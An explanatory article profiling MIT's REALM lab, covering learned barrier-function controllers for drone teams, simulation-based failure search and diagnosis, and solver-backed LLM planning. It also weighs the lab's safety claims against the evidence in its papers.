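GCBF+ relies on a conventional controller to reach the goal, which is little help when robots must cooperate on a task more complicated than flying to a point. In 2025, the group began to combine barrier functions with reinforcement learning. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) presented DGPPO in *Discrete GCBF proximal policy optimization for multi-agent safe optimal control*. DGPPO learns both a barrier function and a controller for a shared task without knowing the equations of motion. They tested it in three simulators with the same settings throughout. It was as safe as the most cautious competing methods and performed the tasks as well as methods that ignored safety.

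The paper on their next algorithm, Def-MARL, won the student paper award at the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference (RSS) and was a finalist for the overall best paper award. Zhang, the joint first author, announced the student award that June. That award is called both "Best Student Paper" and "Outstanding Student Paper".

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) note in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that most safe reinforcement learning keeps the average violation below a chosen threshold, whereas a drone should never hit anything, which requires a threshold of zero. The standard training method adds a penalty for violations and raises its weight after each one. With a threshold of zero, the weight can never come down again, and training becomes unstable as the weight grows.

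Def-MARL replaces the growing penalty with a budget *z* for the cost of the task. Each plan's score is the larger of its worst safety violation (positive means unsafe, unlike in a barrier function) and the amount by which its cost exceeds *z*. A plan is acceptable if its score is zero or less. Suppose the cost is flight time and the fastest safe plan takes 45 seconds. With a budget of 40, that plan scores 5 and an unsafe 40-second plan with a violation of 0.3 scores 0.3, so neither is acceptable. With a budget of 45, the safe plan scores 0 and is acceptable. During training, the controller learns the best behavior for every budget, and during flight it uses the smallest budget that allows an acceptable plan.

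The group proved that the robots can find this budget without a central computer. Each robot computes the smallest budget that keeps it safe, and the team adopts the largest of these. The theorem assumes that different budgets never lead to the same cost. It also requires the robots to share their budgets, but Zhang, So and colleagues write on their project page that they skipped this step because the robots stayed safe without it in experiments. The theorem therefore covers how to divide up an exact optimization problem, and the evidence that the trained robots are safe comes from experiments.

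Across eight simulated tasks, Def-MARL was as safe as the most conservative methods and performed as well as the most aggressive ones. On real Crazyflie drones, it had safety and success rates of 100% in two tasks, crossing a narrow corridor and keeping a moving target in view. Controllers that repeatedly planned a short way ahead with an explicit model got stuck or behaved unsafely.

The group's other paper at RSS that year uses a learned barrier function to extend this short-range planning. A planner that looks two seconds ahead can miss a crash in the third second, so the barrier function steers it away from states with no safe way out. REALM's *RSS 2025 Paper Announcements* (2025) describes the function as "approximate", which means giving up an exact guarantee in order to plan in real time. Fan's lab and researchers at Georgia Tech tested it on a one-fifth-scale car with deliberately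 bad driving objectives. Later work listed in Zhang's *Publications* includes a hierarchical method that combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning (NeurIPS 2025). It also includes a 2026 paper on avoiding danger across a range of conditions without knowing in advance which conditions make that possible.

### Fan's public claims and the evidence

Fan told MIT in a 2023 profile that learned systems fail because they cope poorly with new data and lack formal guarantees. For every algorithm, she proposed "proving mathematically that a system driven by machine learning satisfies required safety specifications". The profile credits her with safety guarantees for more than 1,000 aerial vehicles, probably based on the 2021 method or its 2023 successor. She said the approach can grow "without sacrificing safety". In 2025 she described GCBF+ as "a shield, or safety filter" in MIT News'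 *MIT engineers help multirobot systems stay in the safety zone*, which says the method "can guarantee" safe operation. Fan does not appear to have spoken publicly about wider AI risk or regulation.

These claims go further than the papers. The 2021 and 2024 theorems are correct, but they apply only if *h* meets its conditions everywhere, just as DryVR's guarantee depends on its learned bounds. Training checks these conditions only at sampled states. A drone with five neighbors involves 48 variables in the 2021 model, and testing just two values of each would mean checking 281 trillion states. The simulated collisions also show that at least one assumption failed. Either the learned function broke the conditions somewhere, some agents started outside the region it certified, or the time steps were too coarse.

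Qin and colleagues proved a guarantee that extends to states outside the training set. If the networks satisfy the conditions with a margin on enough independently sampled flights, they will probably violate the conditions on only a small fraction of new flights from the same distribution. But flying the drones with a learned controller changes the situations they encounter, and the bound doesn't cover this shift. The group therefore kept collecting data with the latest controller until the distribution of training flights nearly matched that of the flights the controller produced. This approach is reasonable, but they left the analysis of whether it works to future work. Even with a perfect match, the guarantee would be only statistical, like DryVR's.

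Fan's lab has been more careful in its technical writing. A table in *Learning safe control for multi-robot systems*, the survey she co-wrote, lists learned certificates as having safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. It lists shielding, in which a separately designed filter overrides unsafe actions, as having both. By that classification, GCBF+ is a learned certificate, so calling it a "shield" suggests a stronger guarantee than it has.

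The correction during flight, which GCBF+ no longer uses, cut the time that drones spent too close together by more than 80% in the largest maze test. It can still fail when no available action satisfies the condition. It also relies on the learned *h*, so it will enforce the wrong boundary if the network gives a dangerous state a positive value.

Separate verification could in principle close the gap by proving that a trained network meets the conditions in every state. The GCBF+ theorem reduces the work, because a verifier would have to examine one function and one drone's surroundings instead of all 1,024 drones. But those surroundings include the neighbors' own neighbors, whose positions affect what the neighbors do. Zhang and colleagues call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible", and the survey lists changing connections between robots and delayed messages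 as further obstacles.

The hardware tests show that the controllers work outside a simulator on a small scale. No more than eight drones flew at once, and 32 trials without a collision are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate as high as 9% per trial.

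## The REALM lab's people, partners and newer research

Learned certificates fall under "certified learning for control", one of four research themes that the Reliable Autonomous Systems Lab (REALM) lists in MIT REALM's *Our Research*. The others are automated testing, verification and design optimization; safe human-robot interaction and planning; and human-machine interaction based on large language models (LLMs). The language-model theme is the newest. An older version of the lab's site, MIT REALM's *Welcome to REALM!*, from about 2024, lists only the other three.

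In 2026 the site listed 25 people besides Fan, including Charles Dawson, who had already finished his doctorate and left. Songyuan Zhang and Oswin So did much of the work on teams of drones, including GCBF+ and Def-MARL. In 2023, So and Fan published a related learning method for steering a machine to a target while avoiding danger. It used the epigraph form, the budget technique that Def-MARL later applied to teams.

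Kunal Garg, a postdoc in the lab until 2024, studied machines that break while running. In 2023, Garg, Dawson, Fan and colleagues published a method that uses neural networks to detect a fault and identify the failed part without a model of the machine. Garg is now an assistant professor at Arizona State University, according to MIT REALM's *People*. Two other former postdocs went into industry, Weichao Zhou to Amazon and Kwesi Rutledge to the robotics company Aescape.

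### Searching for likely failures

A car that steers by camera is hard to prove safe, because no short set of equations describes what the camera will see. Dawson's doctoral research instead involved searching a simulator for the ways a machine is likely to fail, then repairing the design.

Dawson told MIT News in *MIT engineers are on a failure-finding mission* (2023) that the Texas blackout of February 2021, which cut off more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, made him wonder whether engineers could have predicted it. Engineers often test systems like power grids with a program that keeps adjusting simulated conditions until it reaches the worst failure it can find. This tends to produce one failure and miss the rest. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) described a search that collects many different failures. In a simulated power grid, conventional searches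 identified one line as the most vulnerable, while the new search found that losing a second line as well could black out the whole grid.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, extended the method to machines that steer by camera. Leaving out some smoothing, RADIUM gives each set of conditions φ, such as the wind or the behavior of other cars, a weight of

*p*(φ) · e^(−max(0, *J*\* − *J*(φ))).

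Here *p*(φ) is how likely the conditions are, *J*(φ) is a cost measuring how badly the simulated run went, and *J*\* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. Conditions that cause a failure keep their full probability, and harmless conditions lose most of theirs. Suppose calm air is 20 times as likely as a strong gust. The drone crashes in the gust, but in calm air its cost is 5 units below *J*\*. Calm air then has a weight of 20 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.13 against 1 for the gust, so the search should visit the gust about seven times as often.

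To sample conditions in these proportions, the program takes small random steps and usually rejects a step that would lower the weight sharply. If the simulator can compute how the cost changes with each condition, the program steers its steps toward failures, which speeds up the search on most problems.

The program repairs the controller in a similar way, sampling new controllers and favoring those that stay close to the original and keep the cost below the threshold on the failures found so far. A repaired controller tends to fail in new ways, so the program alternates between search and repair for a set number of rounds.

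Searching for a variety of failures matters because a narrow search can give false confidence. In the 2023 tests on a drone formation and a power grid, two rival methods appeared to repair every failure they had predicted. Dawson and Fan then tested the repaired designs under 100,000 random conditions and found a long tail of further failures. Only their method accurately predicted how badly its designs could perform.

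In the main hardware test of RADIUM, a one-tenth-scale car had to overtake two others, relying partly on a neural network that steered using depth images. Dawson and colleagues repaired the controller entirely in simulation and then ran the original and repaired versions on the real car.

| Controller | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 runs of the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
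| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

They concluded that the repaired controller was five times safer, but the hardware tests produced only six crashes, five with the original controller and one with the repaired one. If the repair had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favorable about 9% of the time. The improvement in simulation is much too large to be due to chance. The original controller also failed almost six times as often on the real car as in simulation, so the simulator was better at finding kinds of failure than at estimating how often they happen. Part of the improvement came from caution. In one simulated example, the repaired car avoided failure by giving up the risky overtaking maneuver.

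The lab proved that, under certain conditions, the number of steps the search needs to sample failures in the right proportions grows only with about the square of the number of variables. One condition is that the cost changes smoothly, which the team admits is hard to check and untrue when rigid objects touch. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that a machine is safe when the search finds no failures. The search also misses any failure that the simulator doesn't include, such as a loose cable or a lost data packet.

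### Diagnosing a single failure

Dawson's MIT thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to* (2024), combined failure search with a method for diagnosing failures that have already happened. Diagnosis is harder in one respect, because there may be only one real failure to study, while a simulator can produce thousands.

The lab's main example is the breakdown of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022. Over ten days, the airline canceled more than 16,000 flights and disrupted the plans of more than 2 million passengers. In *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025) used public arrival and departure times to estimate hidden quantities, especially how many aircraft each airport had at the start of the day. They modeled planes queuing for runways and ground service, then worked backward from the recorded times to the hidden quantities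 most likely to have produced them.

With so few bad days to learn from, a neural network can easily mistake noise for a pattern. Training it to stay close to its picture of normal days prevents this, but if the pull is too strong, the network misses whatever made the bad days different. The new method, CalNF, makes this balance easier to strike:

1. It draws five random samples from the failure data, with repeats allowed.
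2. It trains a single network on all five samples and on the normal data. A label of five numbers tells the network which data it is looking at: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for normal data, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for the first sample, and so on.
3. During training, it also looks for the label that best fits all the failure data together.

The last step adjusts only five numbers, which leaves little room to fit noise.

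CalNF did best on a drone benchmark. It learned from ten normal flights and 58 data points from one failed flight, then predicted a different failed flight better than any competing method. On the airline data, its lead over the best competing methods was about as large as the variation between training runs. On a simple two-dimensional test, a group of separately trained networks did slightly better, contrary to the paper's claim of an advantage on every problem.

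The airline results suggest how a local storm became a national problem. Ground delays rose at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, where it was severely cold, but not at Las Vegas. Yet from the second day, Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix ran increasingly short of planes. Nearly half the planes bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix passed through Denver or Midway first, so delays there could cause shortages at airports with good weather.

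Fan and Dawson discussed the work in MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025), which calls the placement of reserve aircraft a "leading indicator" of the crisis. The research paper more cautiously offers a "possible causal mechanism" and trends that might serve as early warnings. Nobody outside the airline could compare the estimates with the planes' actual locations. Fan also contrasted a few days of failure data with years of normal data, but the paper's airline benchmark used only nine normal days for training. CalNF does not estimate how likely such a breakdown is, which Dawson and colleagues list among its limitations. By May 2025, Dawson was applying the methods to failures in power networks.

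### Planning with language models

Yilun Hao and Yongchao Chen, both graduate students, lead much of the lab's work on language models, often with Yang Zhang of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. An LLM can interpret a request in ordinary English, but its long plans may exceed a budget or miss a deadline. Hao's systems therefore use the LLM to translate the request into constraints and leave the planning to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying those constraints. A solver cannot process ordinary English, but its plans do not break the constraints it is given.

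Suppose a traveler wants to visit two cities in five days and return home, which takes three flights. The LLM first writes out the steps in words and then turns them into code. If *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the days of the flights, counting from zero, the code requires

*t*₁ = 0, *t*₃ = 4, *t*₁ < *t*₂ < *t*₃.

The solver can choose day 1, 2 or 3 for the middle flight, and further constraints on prices, hotels and restaurants narrow the choice. Given enough time, the solver either finds a plan that satisfies every constraint in the code or proves that none exists. If none exists, it also identifies conflicting constraints, so the LLM can suggest a change, such as a larger budget.

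In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), Hao, Chen and colleagues tested this approach on TravelPlanner, a collection of requests for trips within the United States. They used LLMs available at the time, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

| System | Requests | Produced a plan | Plan met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
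| GPT-4 alone | 1,000 | 100% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview alone | 180 | 100% | 10.0% |
| Mistral Large with solver | 1,000 | 69.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 1,000 | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 1,000 | 95.4% | 93.9% |

The solver clearly helped GPT-4, which was tested on the same 1,000 requests with and without it. The o1-preview figure comes from a separate set of 180 requests.

The last two columns also show the limits of the guarantee. With the solver, Claude 3 Opus produced 954 plans, 15 of which broke a requirement. The solver had approved all 954, so the errors almost certainly arose when the LLM turned the request into code or the solution back into a travel plan. The solver guarantees that a plan fits the constraints in the code, but it doesn't check whether those constraints match the traveler's request.

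*Planning Anything with Rigor* (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024) introduced LLMFP, which needs no worked examples of the task it is given. One task is to buy, roast and ship coffee as cheaply as possible. A company obviously cannot ship a negative amount of coffee, but if the LLM leaves out that constraint, the solver may return a plan that does so, because each negative unit lowers the calculated cost. The plan is absurd, yet it satisfies every constraint the solver received. The wet-road braking example had the same weakness, because the theorem was true but the model was wrong.

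Some questions are hard even for people to translate. When a user asks why the company chose supplier 3, the benchmark's correct answer is to forbid supplier 3 and see how the plan changes, but an LLM could just as reasonably require supplier 3. Adding one example of how to handle each type of question raised GPT-4o's score on the coffee task by 24 points.

LLMFP also has the LLM review its own work and correct the first step that looks wrong. In the tests with GPT-4o, removing this review lowered the average on five tasks with many constraints from 79.1% to 57.2%. The review catches many errors but does not prove the result correct, since the LLM checking the work is the same one that may have misread the request.

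Hao and colleagues reported that LLMFP found the best possible plan 83.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet across nine tasks. The scores for the individual tasks average slightly lower, at 82.8% and 85.6%. The best LLM working alone, o1-preview, found the best possible plan less than half the time.

### Choosing between code and text

An LLM can also solve a problem by writing an ordinary program or by reasoning in words, and neither method is always better. In the LLMFP tests of October 2024, GPT-4o found the best plan for 75.8% of staffing problems when it wrote code and for 2.6% when it answered directly. Those problems require a lot of calculation, which suits a program. For stacking blocks in a given order, it scored 0% with code and 41.5% with a direct answer. When writing code for the block problems, it usually tried to call planning software and got the input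 format wrong.

Chen works on getting LLMs to choose well between writing code and reasoning in text. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab lists Chen's *Steering large language models between code execution and textual reasoning*, a 2025 paper with Fan and three other colleagues, among Fan's selected publications. In July 2025, MIT News reported on a "smart coach" that helps LLMs switch between text and code. In another 2025 paper, Chen, Hao, Zhang and Fan applied code generation to planning for robots. Better switching should produce more correct answers, but an error in a program can still make its answer wrong, just as an error in the translation can make a solver's plan wrong.

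### Newest work

*Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), describes Hao's latest system, which plans from pictures using two models that process both images and text. The smaller model, SimVLM, describes the scene and simulates possible actions. The larger one, GenVLM, uses the description to write files that state the rules and the goal in a standard planning language, and conventional planning software computes the plan. GenVLM then compares the software's results with SimVLM's simulations and revises the files until the two match.

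Hao and colleagues reported that the system succeeded 70.0% of the time on new problems in six simple grid worlds when the graphics resembled its training images, and 54.1% of the time when they looked different. The best earlier methods had a success rate of about 30%, according to MIT AeroAstro's *A better method for planning complex visual tasks*. The system's success rate was above 80% on two three-dimensional tasks, robot collaboration and assembly.

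Comparing the plan with a simulation is a better check than asking one LLM to review itself, but the two models are not independent because GenVLM works from SimVLM's description. If SimVLM mistakes a wall for open floor, GenVLM may write the same mistake into its rules, and the comparison will not reveal it. SimVLM was correct about 87% of the time with familiar graphics and 86% with unfamiliar ones. The team plans to look for ways to detect such errors.

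Other members of the lab had papers at ICLR in 2026. Zhang, So and colleagues presented ReFORM, which learns from recorded data while keeping to the kinds of actions found in the data. MIT REALM has published software for it. Anjali Parashar, a co-author of RADIUM, presented SEED-SET, a method for choosing tests of whether autonomous systems behave ethically, which was a new area for the lab's research on testing.

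### Partners and funding

In a 2023 MIT profile, Fan said the lab was "designing tools that work for actual industry systems". According to the profile, she worked with Ford in 2021 on a method for predicting the probability of future collisions. At the time of the profile, she was also working with Boeing Research and Technology and General Electric Aviation on a NASA-sponsored roadmap for verifying and assuring autonomous systems through 2045. The roadmap is meant to help national decision-makers choose which research to fund. The profile mentions no finished roadmap and no Ford product that uses the collision method, so it shows that industry was interested in Fan's work but not that companies had adopted it.

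The lab's research grants come largely from defense and aerospace agencies. NASA's University Leadership Initiative, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency supported the failure search. MIT News also credits the National Science Foundation, whose support was Dawson's graduate fellowship, according to Dawson and Fan. The Office of Naval Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab funded Hao's 2024 planning studies.
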